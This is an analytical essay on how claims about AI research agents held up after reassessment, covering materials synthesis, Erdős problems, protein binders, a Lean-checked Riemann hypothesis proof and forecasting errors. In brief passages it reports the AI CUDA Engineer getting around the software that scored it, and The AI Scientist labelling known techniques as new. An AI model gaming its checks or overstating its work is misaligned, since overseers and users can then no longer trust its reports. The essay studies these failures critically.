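Besides the withdrawn materials paper, many claims have no retained share because the people who rechecked them measured something different from the first report. The table gives a figure only where both numbers measure the same thing.

| Case | First claim | After reassessment | Premise that failed | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
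| Claude Opus 4.6 on Humanity's Last Exam | 53.1% | 53.0% | Clean score, barely | 0.998 |
| A-Lab, compounds made | 41 | 36 (developers), 3 (critics) | Correct, in part | 0.88 or 0.07 |
| DeepMind's agent on Erdős problems, May 2026 | 9 resolved | 4 clearly, a fifth arguably | Correct, in part | 0.44 to 0.56 |
| AI CUDA Engineer | 10 to 100 times as fast | 10% to 100% faster | Clean score | about 0.01 |
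| A-Lab, new compounds | 41 | None shown | New | 0 |
| GPT-5 on Erdős problems, October 2025 | 10 new solutions | 10 published solutions | New | 0 |
| Developers' own estimate, early 2025 | AI cut their time by 20% | AI raised it by 19% | Correct | below 0 |
| ChemCrow and Coscientist | Tools give GPT-4 new chemical abilities | Large gains on specialised tasks, no broad gain on two exams | Tools caused it, in part | |
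| AlphaEvolve | Evolutionary search finds record solutions | Solutions stand, but simple sampling rivals a similar system | Scaffold caused it, unproven | |
| AI co-scientist | Solved a decade-long problem in two days | Inferred the last step from a brief containing the main clue | New, in part | |
| ART | Novel enzyme system | Specialists probably knew of it | New, disputed | |
| The AI Scientist | Its paper passes peer review | One of three hand-picked papers | Would happen again, unknown | |
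| Devin | Autonomous software engineer | 3 of 20 tasks | Would happen again | |
| AI for materials scientists | 44% more new materials | MIT disavowed the data | Correct | undefined |

Seven of the 14 rows have a number, but averaging them would be meaningless because they mix speeds, counts, scores and working time. Two of the seven also come from A-Lab, and the share of compounds it made depends on whose rule about disordered crystals one accepts. The zeros refer only to whether results were new.

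The weak point was novelty or correctness in eight rows and the contribution of the tools or the scaffold in only two. The lower count doesn't show that tools usually contributed as much as reported, because their contribution is harder to check. A chemist can compare a published compound with a database of known crystals, but testing a tool's contribution requires new runs of the system, which outsiders often cannot do.

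### Why the table is not a rate

Outsiders are more likely to recheck striking claims, especially if they look wrong. Suppose developers make 100 claims and 20 are inflated. If outsiders recheck half of those 20 and a tenth of the sound ones, they will examine ten inflated claims and eight sound ones. Anyone who reads only the rechecks will conclude that 56% of claims are inflated, almost three times the true figure. A recheck that confirms a claim is also less newsworthy than one that overturns it, which makes inflated claims seem even more common.

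Another bias works in the opposite direction. An inflated claim about an unreleased system can stand indefinitely because nobody outside the company can test it. Developers whose agents fail usually announce nothing. These unannounced failures don't change the share of announcements that were too high, but their absence makes agents look more dependable than they are.

Reassessments can also go out of date, as the crashed experiments of the first AI Scientist and the developers' 19% slowdown both have.

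### Samples chosen without regard to the result

Measuring how often first reports were too high would require a list of claims drawn up before anyone knew which would fail. No such list seems to exist for claims about AI agents, but social scientists have one in SCORE, a large project that extracts claims from published papers and has other researchers evaluate them. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) has an agent reanalyse 180 of SCORE's studies five times each. It measures how far the new effect size is from the original and whether most runs support the same conclusion.

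*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) audited papers written by AI systems, testing whether a checker with a fixed budget could trace claims to their evidence. The checker left 7.2% of XCIENTIST's records unverified, compared with 41.8% to 58.6% for the comparison systems. GPT-6 Astra then searched more widely for evidence on the unverified records. Of the 172 from the comparison systems, it judged that 113 had support, 34 (20%) had drifted from the evidence and 25 remained unclear. The second version of The AI Scientist did worst, with 16 of 51 judged to have drifted.

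The model judged most of the claims that had looked uncheckable to be sound. When people reviewed 20 selected records with access to more evidence, they kept the model's label for 14. The 20% is a share of only the records that were hard to check, so it is not an error rate for all claims.

### Thirty-six studies from major journals

The best sample chosen without regard to outcome comes from a neighbouring field, scientific machine learning. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 36 studies from *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals that each introduced a deep-learning model for a scientific prediction, such as how a stretch of DNA affects a gene. They took the first set of suitable studies that covered eight fields, without using baseline results to choose them.

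Claude Opus 5 then wrote an ordinary prediction program for each task. It had the study's training data but no internet access, pretrained models or graphics processors, and its program could run for at most 30 minutes. A separate program scored the predictions on answers that Claude could not see. The comparison also needs a trivial predictor, for example one that always gives the average value:

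Share of gain matched = (simple model − trivial predictor) / (published model − trivial predictor)

If the trivial predictor scores 50%, the published model 90% and the simple model 88.2%, the simple model achieves 38.2 of the published model's 40 points of improvement over the trivial predictor, or 95.5%. The median share across the 36 studies was also 95.5%. The mean was lower, at 85.7%, because the simple models did badly on a few tasks, and it falls to 79.6% if failed attempts count as zero. The simple model equalled or beat the published one in 12 studies. With only 36 studies, the true proportion of such cases could be anywhere from about 20% to 50%.

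"Simple" is a loose description, because the prompt asked only for a reasonable model. Of the 157 programs that produced a score, 47 used PyTorch, which is mainly a library for neural networks. Claude could often read the published score in the task's documentation. But memory of the papers probably explains little of the result. In a companion test on nine tasks, the median share was 88% with the paper's text and all the data, 83% without the text, and 17% when Claude had no training data.

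The study is only an analogy for claims about agents. The published models were specialised predictors, so the comparison provides no evidence about tools, leaked answers or repeated attempts. Calculating a retained share also requires knowing what each paper compared its model with. In the example above, the published model leads the simple one by 1.8 points. If the paper had claimed a 40-point gain over the trivial predictor, only 4.5% of the claim would remain. If it had claimed a 2-point gain over an earlier model that scored 88%, 90% would remain. The result does show that peer reviewers at leading journals often accept a complex method that hasn't been compared with a strong simple one. The work on evolutionary code search lacked the same comparison.

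### Protein binders tested by two outside firms

Some claims about agents had already undergone a strong check when they were first reported. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (August 2026) reported that Claude had designed binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target protein. Many drugs work by attaching to a protein this way. Two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, worked without scientific guidance after the first prompt. They decided where on each target the binder should attach, ran existing specialist design programs, and selected the most promising candidates.

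Two outside firms, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins. They found binders for 14 of 15 targets, and 354 of the 1,320 designs (27%) bound. None of the 90 designs for the remaining target, maltose-binding protein, had confirmed binding. Its smooth surface offers little for a binder to hold on to.

Anthropic left out a sixteenth target as inconclusive because its protein clumped and stuck to other things, and disclosed this in a footnote. Counting it as a failure would lower the success rate from 93% of targets to 88%, which hardly changes the conclusion.

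The comparison with other designers is less certain. Anthropic's figure for a typical hit rate, 10% to 15%, comes from a public database of designs made for other targets and with other budgets. Adaptyv Bio had held a competition on one target, which allows a closer comparison. Mythos Preview's designs bound to that target 40% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the entrants' designs, and its top-ranked design outperformed the winner. But the model could use up to 2,500 hours on Nvidia H100 chips for that target, probably far more than most entrants had.

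It is also unclear how much credit Claude deserves. Claude chose, combined and operated the specialist programs that generated the structures and sequences. Running the same programs from a fixed script, with the same computing budget, would have measured what Claude's decisions added.

The laboratory results are good evidence that the proteins bind. They don't show that the binders do anything useful, because the firms did not test whether binding changes what the target does in a cell. Anthropic acknowledges that a binder is only the first step towards a drug and plans more measurements to confirm the hit rates. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* points out that the headline figures still come from Anthropic, although it didn't do the laboratory work.

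### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed a stricter test. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from a well-understood set, lie on one line. These zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Alpöge released the proof on 20 November 2026 as about 17 million lines of Lean, with no conventional paper.

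Lean's users and developers certified it the next day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds:

- **The statement is right.** Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a formal version of the hypothesis that specialists had vetted. Alpöge could not have made the problem easier by restating it.
- **The code compiles.** Dozens of people ran it without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
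- **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools compared the final theorem with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
- **The proof is valid.** Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted every step. Two of these checkers come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false one, given standard set theory.

The checkers worked on an inert copy of the proof, so hidden code in the original files could not interfere with the check. This precaution matters because programs written by the AI CUDA Engineer had exploited a flaw in the software that scored them.

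The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran separate checks at the University of Waterloo. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out any extra assumption. Rubinstein used Claude Code to run the checks, but the proof checkers determined the result. On 25 November a group at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, which also passed.

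*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from Alpöge's account, which is the main source for who did what. Alpöge was trying to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he steered the project to the corresponding situation for the real problem. From there, Claude supplied much of the advanced technique and some of the central ideas, and in Alpöge's words it "far outpaced me near the finish line". The timeline starts on 6 October with an argument OpenAI had announced and ends on 16 November.

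The proof checkers established that the argument is correct, but they cannot show whether Claude would have found it without Alpöge or whether another specialist could have guided Claude to it. It is also unclear how much Lean's error messages helped during the search, when Lean would have been a tool rather than an external checker. Answering these questions would take further attempts with a different mathematician or with none.

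Mathematicians also do not yet understand the proof. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the checks do not explain it. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide in ordinary mathematical language, but it still depends on 13 statements it does not prove. The result is correct and new to specialists, but it is too early to judge how much it will explain.

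### Whether an external checker explains the difference

These cases suggest that claims hold up when an outside check is easy to run, and fail when a system judges its own work. Ding and colleagues make a similar argument, ranking checks from formal proof at the top, through software tests and physical measurements, to a model's own opinion at the bottom. Nine of the systems in their survey run a full research loop by themselves, but only one of the nine had an outside check within the loop, and that system predates language models.

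Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, emphasises the cost of testing. Mathematicians and programmers can test a candidate almost for free, and often immediately, so a system can generate huge numbers of candidates and keep the good ones. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive, and answers only part of the question.

GPT-4 gave higher ratings to fluent chemistry answers that contained invented facts. A-Lab's own software classified its syntheses as successful, and The AI Scientist labelled well-known techniques as new. Novelty is hard for any system to judge because no program can certify that an idea has never appeared before.

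*Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) tested ten automated novelty checks on 45 machine-generated ideas. Human annotators had compared the ideas with a pool of papers and judged 28 new and 17 already done. The check from The AI Scientist's second version rejected 14 of the new ideas (50%) and 10 of the old ones (59%), so it barely distinguished new ideas from old ones. Two other checks rejected nearly everything, and two rejected nothing. Only one person judged each idea, the judgments were often close, and the sample deliberately included some ideas that automated checks had raised doubts about. Even so, the results give little reason to trust a system's own statement that its work is new.

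But several claims failed even though their results were easy to check. The AI CUDA Engineer found a way around its automatic test for correctness. The 36 deep-learning studies were scored objectively on held-out data, which measured accuracy properly but could not show that a simpler model would have done nearly as well. Similarly, checking a proof's logic doesn't show whether the result is new. The GPT-5.2 proof of Erdős problem 333 answered a question that Erdős had settled in 1977.

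Other claims held up, although checking them was slow or expensive. Testing the proteins required laboratory work that typically takes weeks. AI co-scientist's main hypothesis matched the results of years of experiments, and Zitnik notes that laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI systems. In the audit of AI-written papers, the checker found support for two-thirds of the comparison systems' unverified records once it could search for longer.

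The explanation should therefore give more weight to whether a check is independent than to how easy it is to run, and it should require the check to test the disputed premise. A laboratory can confirm that a protein binds without showing that Claude deserves the credit, and Lean can confirm a theorem without showing that it is new. Easier checks mainly let people find errors sooner and let a system discard more candidates.

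Claims in mathematics and programming may also have held up better because the models were more often right to begin with. Developers can use proof checkers and software tests to train models as well as to check their output. Comparing mathematics with biology cannot separate the effect of this training from the effect of checking. A fairer test would take one model's claims in one field and compare those that were checked independently before publication with those that were not.

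### Forecasts that were too low

Although some claims about AI were inflated, people have tended to underestimate its progress over the past 18 months, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd, who writes about AI progress, compared forecasts by several groups, and Todd's own, with what had happened by October 2026. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred.

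| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, in human working time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
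| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher, 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: none yet | None yet |

The mathematical problem OpenAI solved was Navier–Stokes, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It is one of the Millennium problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. The Riemann hypothesis is another, and its proof came four weeks after Todd's article. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that superforecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Just before the announcement, the projected date for Riemann on the forecasting site Metaculus was still around 2035. Mowshowitz cautions that many users there do not keep their forecasts up to date, so their real expectation was probably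 somewhat earlier.

Todd's comparison is not a random sample of forecasts either. Several of the questions cover closely related abilities, so one unexpected acceleration could make the forecasts for all of them wrong. Todd blames much of the error on uncertainty in early 2025 about whether a recent speed-up would last. Test scores can also be too high for the reasons given earlier, but that can't explain the whole pattern, because leaked answers can't produce a new proof or revenue.

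The last row of the table illustrates the difference between progress in ability and effects on the economy. Company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic, but only slightly. Todd found that what they predicted for six months ahead usually took six to 18 months.

Individual claims can be too high while forecasts are too low because the two errors concern different dates. A claim describes what a system can do now, and a forecast describes what later systems will do. If an ability grows steadily, an inflated claim about it is a claim made too early. Suppose the ability doubles every *T* months and a first report has a retained share of *R*. The ability will reach the reported level after:

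Delay = *T* × log₂(1/*R*)

If ability doubles every 12 months, a retained share of 0.5 means that the report was a year early, and a share of 0.88 means that it was about two months early. A forecaster who expected ability to double only every three years would soon be further off than a developer who exaggerated. Suppose a developer claims that an agent can do ten-hour tasks when its real limit is five hours. Two years later the limit is 20 hours, but the slow forecaster, starting from the correct figure of five, predicted about eight, which is too low by a factor of 2.5, while the developer's claim was too high by a factor of two.

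Something similar happened in mathematics. Within eight months of the mistaken announcement about ten Erdős problems, a model had refuted the unit distance conjecture. In August 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* corrected another exaggerated impression. Anthropic had asked Claude to tackle the Riemann hypothesis and obtained a smaller result about the zeta function instead. That result held up, and its proof passed Lean's standard validation tool. The article was also right that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution that week. Alpöge released the proof about three months later.

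An overstated claim can become true later only if it is about what AI can do. Better models will not make A-Lab's 41 compounds new, and they cannot supply the missing data behind the materials paper.
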